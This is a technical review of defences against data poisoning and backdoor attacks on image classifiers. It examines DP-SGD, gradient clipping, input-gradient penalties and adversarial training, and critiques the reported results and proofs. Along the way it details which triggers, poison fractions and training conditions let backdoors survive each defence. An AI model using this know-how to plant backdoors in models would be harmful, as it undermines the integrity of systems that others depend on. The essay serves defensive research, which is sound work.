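Clipping gradients leaves the model the same size, and the classifier can still reach any weights if training lasts long enough. In a linear regression whose inputs all have the same length, clipping has the same effect as replacing the squared error with a loss that grows only linearly once the error is large.

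Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved that the privacy guarantee makes learners resistant to an attacker who can poison only a few examples. If the attacker wants to lower some non-negative objective, k poisoned examples can't bring its expected value below e^(−kε) times its value without poison. At ε = 1, five examples could lower it by a factor of at most about 150. For 500 examples the limit is about 10^217, so the bound doesn't rule out most backdoor attacks. In the paper's experiments, private learners were also vulnerable to enough poison, though they resisted it better than the theory predicted.

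### Are poisoned gradients different?

The idea of using DP-SGD as a general defence against poisoning draws heavily on Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues' 2020 paper, *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*. They claim that poisoned examples of all kinds produce gradients that are longer than those of clean examples and point in a different direction. Gradient shaping, their name for a defence that reduces both differences, wouldn't need to be designed for a particular attack.

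They tested this claim on a backdoor by retraining a small network that could already classify pictures of clothes, using data in which 1% of the images were patched and labelled "coat". The gradients from the poisoned images were much longer than the others at first, but the difference shrank over the 20 epochs of retraining as the network learned the patch. A harmless new rule would also produce large errors at first, so long gradients indicate unfamiliar examples, not specifically poisoned ones.

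Hong and colleagues tested the defence against attacks without triggers. One attack flipped labels at random to lower the accuracy of a logistic classifier. When the attacker added flipped examples equal to 40% of the clean data, accuracy fell by 2.8% of its original value without clipping and by 1.1% with it. Clipping didn't help against a stronger attack on overall accuracy, and a low clipping norm made the damage slightly worse.

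Another attack used a single poisoned example to change the answer on one chosen test example. On a set of purchase records, a clipping norm of 0.1 cut its success rate from 47% to 9%. On CIFAR-10, the same norm cut it from 50% to 21%, but the network lost 48% of its accuracy. A setting that included noise gave the same protection with a loss of only 15%, so noise can't explain the larger loss. The learning rate may explain it. Hong and colleagues kept it at 0.02, so with a clipping norm of 0.1 no step could move the weights by more than 0.002, and the network probably hadn't finished learning. Slow training may also account for part of the protection, as it seems to have done in several earlier experiments.

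Another result suggests that shortening the poisoned gradients is only part of the explanation. When Hong and colleagues used DP-SGD only while retraining on poisoned purchase records, the one-example attack succeeded 18% of the time. When they used it only in the earlier, clean stage and retrained on the poison in the ordinary way, the attack succeeded 17% of the time. Nothing limited the poisoned gradient in the second case, so the earlier training must have left a model that was harder to change.

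The attacker can also add more examples. On the purchase records, lowering the clipping norm from 8 to 0.1 raised the average number of poisoned examples needed from 1.1 to 5.4, but the attack still worked on at least 95% of its targets. With enough noise to lower that success rate to 7%, the logistic classifier lost 75% of its accuracy. *Witches' Brew* (2020), which presents another attack on single images, reports a similar trade-off on CIFAR-10, where the model lost over 20% of its clean accuracy when the attack's success rate was held below 15%. These results are discouraging for defending against backdoors, because a backdoor attacker normally adds hundreds of examples.

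### DP-SGD against triggers

Two later studies tested DP-SGD on backdoors directly and got nearly opposite results. In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) stamped a 4-by-4-pixel patch on some CIFAR-10 images from one class and gave them another class's label. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet to extract features and trained only the last layers. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and tried several triggers. The table shows results with DP-SGD. Without it, clean accuracy was 91% in the first study and 94% to 95% in the second, and each attack succeeded at least 95% of the time.

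| Study | Trigger | Poisoned images | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razmi and colleagues | 4 by 4 patch | about 500 | 88.7% | 1% or less |
| Gao and colleagues | 3 by 3 checkerboard | 500 | 71.4% | 99.9% |
| Gao and colleagues | 2 by 2 checkerboard | 500 | 71.7% | 99.7% |
| Gao and colleagues | 2 by 2 random patch | 500 | 71.1% | 4.1% |
| Gao and colleagues | random pattern over the whole image | 2,500 | 70.1% | 99.9% |
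| Gao and colleagues | slight warping of the image | 2,500 | 69.2% | 57.6% |

The ResNet-18 lost more than 20 points of clean accuracy and still learned both checkerboards almost perfectly. If limiting gradients worked by restricting the network to the simpler of two tasks, the network would often keep the backdoor.

Pretraining probably explains some of the difference between the studies. Razmi and colleagues used pretrained features that already separated the classes well, and a network that only retrains its last layers can't build a new detector for the patch. Gao and colleagues' network had to learn everything from scratch, the setting in which Li and colleagues found that networks learn backdoors first. But the amount of noise also differed, with Gao and colleagues using a noise multiplier of 0.1 and Razmi and colleagues using enough noise for a privacy guarantee of ε = 2. Neither study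 varied pretraining and noise separately.

Even with pretrained features, Razmi and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the settings. More noise lowered both accuracy and attack success, but by proportions that depended on the optimiser. With a low learning rate, heavy noise and a small clipping norm, the backdoor succeeded more often than it did at some larger norms. They suspect that under these limits the network could hardly learn the ordinary images but still picked up the trigger, which is striking and always the same. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could not detect this.

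### Does privacy explain the protection?

Oprea and Jagielski (2021) argue in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* that clipping explains much of DP-SGD's success and that privacy itself isn't a defence. To separate the two, they used a private form of logistic regression that adds a random term to the loss and doesn't clip gradients. The task was to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, and the attacker replaced five training examples with mislabelled copies of one test image.

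A vulnerability score of 0 means the defence fully repairs the damage to the target image, and 1 means it does no better than ordinary training. The median score was 9 at ε = 2, 17 at ε = 1 and 27 at ε = 0.5, so vulnerability rose as privacy became stronger (smaller ε). Clipping without noise did better, but not reliably. With the best clipping norm, the model was less vulnerable than an ordinary one for 60% of the target images, and with two other norms for 45% and 50%.

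The scale exaggerates the case against privacy because it compares the private model trained on poisoned data with an ordinary model trained on clean data. Suppose the ordinary model's loss on the target is 0.01 without poison and 0.03 with it, while the private model's loss is 0.30 either way. The poison has no effect on the private model, yet that model's vulnerability score is (0.30 − 0.01)/(0.03 − 0.01) = 14.5. Oprea and Jagielski reply that a wrong answer counts the same whether poison or privacy caused it. That is reasonable for someone choosing a model, but it doesn't show that private models learn more from poison.

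Razmi and colleagues' results support the same conclusion better, and with a real trigger. They tested PATE, a privacy-preserving method in which 200 "teacher" models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on labels for a student model's training images. Noise added to the votes provides the privacy. PATE worked best against the backdoor without noise, when the student skipped any image on which too few teachers agreed. That version gives no privacy guarantee. It works because the poison is spread thinly over many teachers, and those that haven't learned the trigger disagree with those that have.

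ALIBI, a method that adds noise only to the labels, did about as well as DP-SGD. With a tenth of the attacked class poisoned, it cut attack success to 1% or less with a clean accuracy of 89.5%, slightly above DP-SGD's 88.7%. ALIBI doesn't clip gradients, so stopping this attack requires neither clipping nor full privacy. None of these methods restricts which functions the network can represent, though some may lower its complexity in practice by slowing training.

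### Penalising sensitivity to the input

Granziol's defence penalises the other gradient. It trains the network to minimise

average of L + (κ/2) · average of ‖∇ₓL‖²

where L is the loss on one image and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels. A larger κ makes sharp responses more expensive. A trigger has to change the model's answer by altering a few pixels, so a model that responds gently to every pixel should find that hard to learn.

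Granziol works this out for kernel ridge regression and gives the weights as the solution of

(K + λI + κG)α = y

where G measures how steep the score is at the training images. The effective degrees of freedom then fall as κ rises, which makes this defence a reduction in complexity in the same sense as raising λ. The equation has a slip, since minimising the penalised error gives K⁻¹G where the paper has G, but the degrees of freedom fall in the corrected version too. With the correction, the penalty for a linear model is exactly a larger λ, as Granziol says it should be. It must then also have the weaknesses of a larger λ, such as favouring the attacker when the trigger is stronger than the real task.

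The equation penalises the slope of the model's score, while the experiments penalise the slope of its loss. These can move in opposite directions. For example, if a logistic classifier gives a training image a score of 2 in favour of its label, q is 0.119. Doubling all the weights raises the score to 4 and lowers q to 0.018. The score becomes twice as steep, and an ordinary weight penalty would become four times as large. But the slope of the loss, q‖w‖, falls by 70%, so the penalty on its square falls by a factor of about 11. A network can therefore reduce this penalty by becoming more confident about its training images, including the poisoned ones.

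Another of Granziol's theorems is that the loss's sensitivity to the input never increases in any direction during training. The proof accounts for the effect of the penalty but not of the ordinary loss. A linear model that starts with zero weights has no sensitivity to any pixel and must gain some to learn anything, so the theorem can't hold throughout training.

### The kernel interpretation

Granziol also interprets the penalty as a wider kernel, whose new width is given by ℓ² plus a constant times κ. This is roughly right, because the penalty and a wider kernel both suppress parts of the score that change rapidly from one input to the next. (Granziol calls this a high-pass filter, but a filter that suppresses rapid changes is low-pass.) But they aren't equivalent. Without a weight penalty, kernel ridge regression fits every training label exactly at any width, whereas the input-gradient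 penalty still smooths the score.

The earlier kernel calculations showed that the wider kernel makes it easier for triggered images to count as near copies of the poison, whereas Granziol says it makes this harder. For a distance of 3, raising ℓ from 10 to 30 raises the similarity from 0.96 to 0.995. The wider kernel protects the model only by also extending the influence of the clean examples.

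The same calculations contradicted Granziol's claim that a wider kernel always fits the training labels worse. The mistake is in the proof, which relies on the sum of the eigenvalues of K staying the same but concludes that every fraction σ/(σ + λ) falls. If the sum stays the same and some eigenvalues fall, others have to rise. For example, widening the kernel might change three eigenvalues as follows, with λ = 1:

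| | Narrower kernel | Wider kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 100, 10, 1 | 108, 2.9, 0.1 |
| Fractions kept | 0.990, 0.909, 0.500 | 0.991, 0.744, 0.091 |
| Effective degrees of freedom | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The total falls, as Granziol concludes, because the strongest pattern could gain almost nothing more, while the weak ones could lose a lot. This result is better for a defender than the theorem's would be, because the defence needn't harm a real task that depends on the strongest patterns.

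### Longer training brings the backdoor back

Granziol tested the penalty on 110-layer residual networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The trigger was a small L shape near a corner. The following results, apparently for CIFAR-10, are from training with a poison fraction of 2% and random cropping and flipping.

| κ | Clean accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Clean accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
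|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

With the strongest penalty and 90 epochs of training, the attack succeeded only 6.6% of the time. This is close to no effect, because a network that misclassifies 25% of images would give the attacker's label about 3% of the time by accident if its errors were spread evenly over the nine other classes. But training the same network for five times as long raised attack success to 70.7%, while clean accuracy rose by only four points.

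The paper concludes that the penalty and augmentation together produce "the first known neural networks which are immune to data poisoning". The table doesn't support this, because the network that resisted the trigger lost that resistance when it trained for longer on the same task with the same penalty. The paper recommends combining the penalty with augmentation and more training to get models that are both accurate and robust, but all three networks that trained for longer had an attack success rate above 70%.

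Granziol finds some improvement in the trade-off between accuracy and safety from longer training, though it is small. At an attack success rate of about 82%, clean accuracy was 80.9% after 90 epochs and 82.3% after 450. But in one comparison, the extra training cancelled out a stronger penalty. The network with κ = 30,000 trained for 90 epochs and the one with κ = 100,000 trained for 450 epochs both had about 79% clean accuracy and 71% to 72% attack success.

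This may happen because the penalty depends on the slope of the loss. As the network trains for longer, it becomes more confident about its training images, and the penalty on them falls even if the response to the trigger gets sharper. The penalty may also slow learning, so that the network hadn't yet learned the trigger at 90 epochs. Measuring the slopes of both the score and the loss during training would help to distinguish these explanations.

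The attack in these runs is also stronger than ordinary poisoning. The training program may add the trigger each time it loads an image from outside the target class, so about 84% of these images carry it at least once over 90 epochs, and practically all do over 450. An attacker would need to control the training program to do this. Granziol also tested fixed sets of poisoned images, without augmentation and for 90 epochs, and found broadly similar results with slightly lower attack success. The effect of training longer on a fixed set is still unknown.

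The values of κ look very large partly because the program computes the penalty from the gradient of the loss averaged over a batch, which divides each image's gradient by the batch size before squaring it. With batches of 128 images, a κ of 100,000 in the program corresponds to about 1,600 in the formula. Anyone who reused the program with larger batches would unintentionally weaken the penalty.

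### Does adversarial training help the attacker?

Adversarial training also makes a model less sensitive to its input. For each training image, it searches for the small change that raises the loss most, then trains on the changed image with the original label. If the change can have any direction but only a small length, the loss rises by approximately that length times ‖∇ₓL‖, so the method resembles Granziol's penalty without squaring the gradient norm. It is usually used to protect models from adversarial examples, which are images that someone has slightly altered after training to cause a mistake.

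Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarial training made backdoors much more successful. They put a small patch on images from the target class, left the labels correct, and used a poison fraction of 5%. Each cell below gives the result for ordinary training, then for adversarial training.

| Data | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
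|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% / 98.8% | 17.2% / 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% / 79.3% | 64.1% / 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 72.4% / 55.5% | 3.9% / 65.4% |

On CIFAR-10 with a poison fraction of 0.5%, a method that proves small changes can't alter a network's answer raised attack success from 82% to 100% and lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 51%. Weng and colleagues also tried Lipschitz regularisation, which limits how steeply the output can change and so is the closest of their methods to Granziol's penalty. It lowered attack success on MNIST from 17% to 6% but raised it on CIFAR-10 from 64% to 76%.

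Weng and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks ignore fragile details and rely on robust features, and that a trigger is a robust feature. Their evidence is a picture of which pixels affected the networks' answers on an ImageNet example. One NeurIPS reviewer called this explanation too weak and asked how the effect relates to model complexity and regularisation. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) described the finding more narrowly, saying that robust models more readily learn triggers that agree with the image's class.

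The relation to regularisation depends on how the method limits changes to the image. Weng and colleagues' adversary could change every pixel, but only by a small amount. Suppose two classes really differ by 0.2 in each of 400 pixels, and the trigger changes each of 9 pixels by 1.

| | Real difference | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Length ‖δ‖ | 4 | 3 |
| Weight norm needed to change a linear score by 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
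| Share that the adversary can erase, at 0.1 per pixel | 50% | 10% |
| Share that the adversary can erase, at 0.2 per pixel | 100% | 20% |

A penalty on squared weights and adversarial training with a limit on how much each pixel can change both make a model smoother, but they have opposite effects on a trigger that is a small, bright patch. The weight penalty favours the real task here, because the trigger needs the larger norm. The adversarial training favours the trigger, because the adversary can erase many faint differences but only weaken a few strong ones. A faint pattern over the whole image should therefore be a much less effective trigger under this kind of adversarial training.

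Gao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 agree with that prediction. When they blended a faint cartoon into whole images, adversarial training with a limit of 4/255 per pixel cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 5%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 87.2%. An attack that used a 3-by-3-pixel patch on correctly labeled images still succeeded 100% of the time at a limit of 12/255, where clean accuracy was down to about 80%. At 16/255 the attack failed, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. The calculation above doesn't explain the attack's sudden failure.

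Adversarial training that moves pixels instead of changing their brightness lowered the patch attack's success rate to 3% at a clean accuracy of 84%, probably because it distorts the patch, but it didn't work well against the blended cartoon. Random movements that reduced clean accuracy by the same amount left the patch attack working 45% of the time. Against the blended cartoon, random noise left the attack working 57% of the time, compared with 5% for brightness-changing adversarial training at a similar accuracy. Searching for the worst change therefore protects much better than random augmentation.

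These results mean that the trade-off isn't universal, although *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) presents it as the general observation of this research, and that a defender would have to know the type of trigger to choose the right adversary. Gao and colleagues therefore use both adversaries at once. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average attack success rate from 97% to 2.4%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%, more than tripling the error rate. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from about 76% to 57%, and one blended pattern still worked 23% of the time.

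The poisoned images' labels may matter as much as the trigger's shape. In an experiment by Manoj and Blum with mislabelled poison, ordinary training gave an attack success rate of 100% at every poison fraction from 5% up, while adversarial training kept it at 5% or less. If a trigger is small enough for the adversary to add or remove, the model has to give a mislabelled image and its clean original the same answer. Training can't satisfy both labels, and the clean images are in the majority. In Manoj and Blum's experiment, the training loss under adversarial changes rose from 0.09 to 0.41 as the poison fraction increased, which is what such a conflict would produce. The poison in Weng and colleagues' experiments had correct labels, so it created no such conflict. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) proposes a form of adversarial training designed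 for poisoned data.

Adversarial training may also affect how well other defences work. Weng and colleagues tested two methods that look for poisoned images in the training data. On ImageNet, with 5% of the data poisoned, both methods found all the mislabelled poisoned images after ordinary training, but only about half of the correctly labelled ones after adversarial training. A method that reconstructs the trigger from the finished network and then trains the network to ignore it did better on adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the success rate of a complex watermark trigger from 93% to 1% after adversarial training, and from 100% to 39% after ordinary training. These comparisons changed both the labels and the training method, so they don't show which made the difference.
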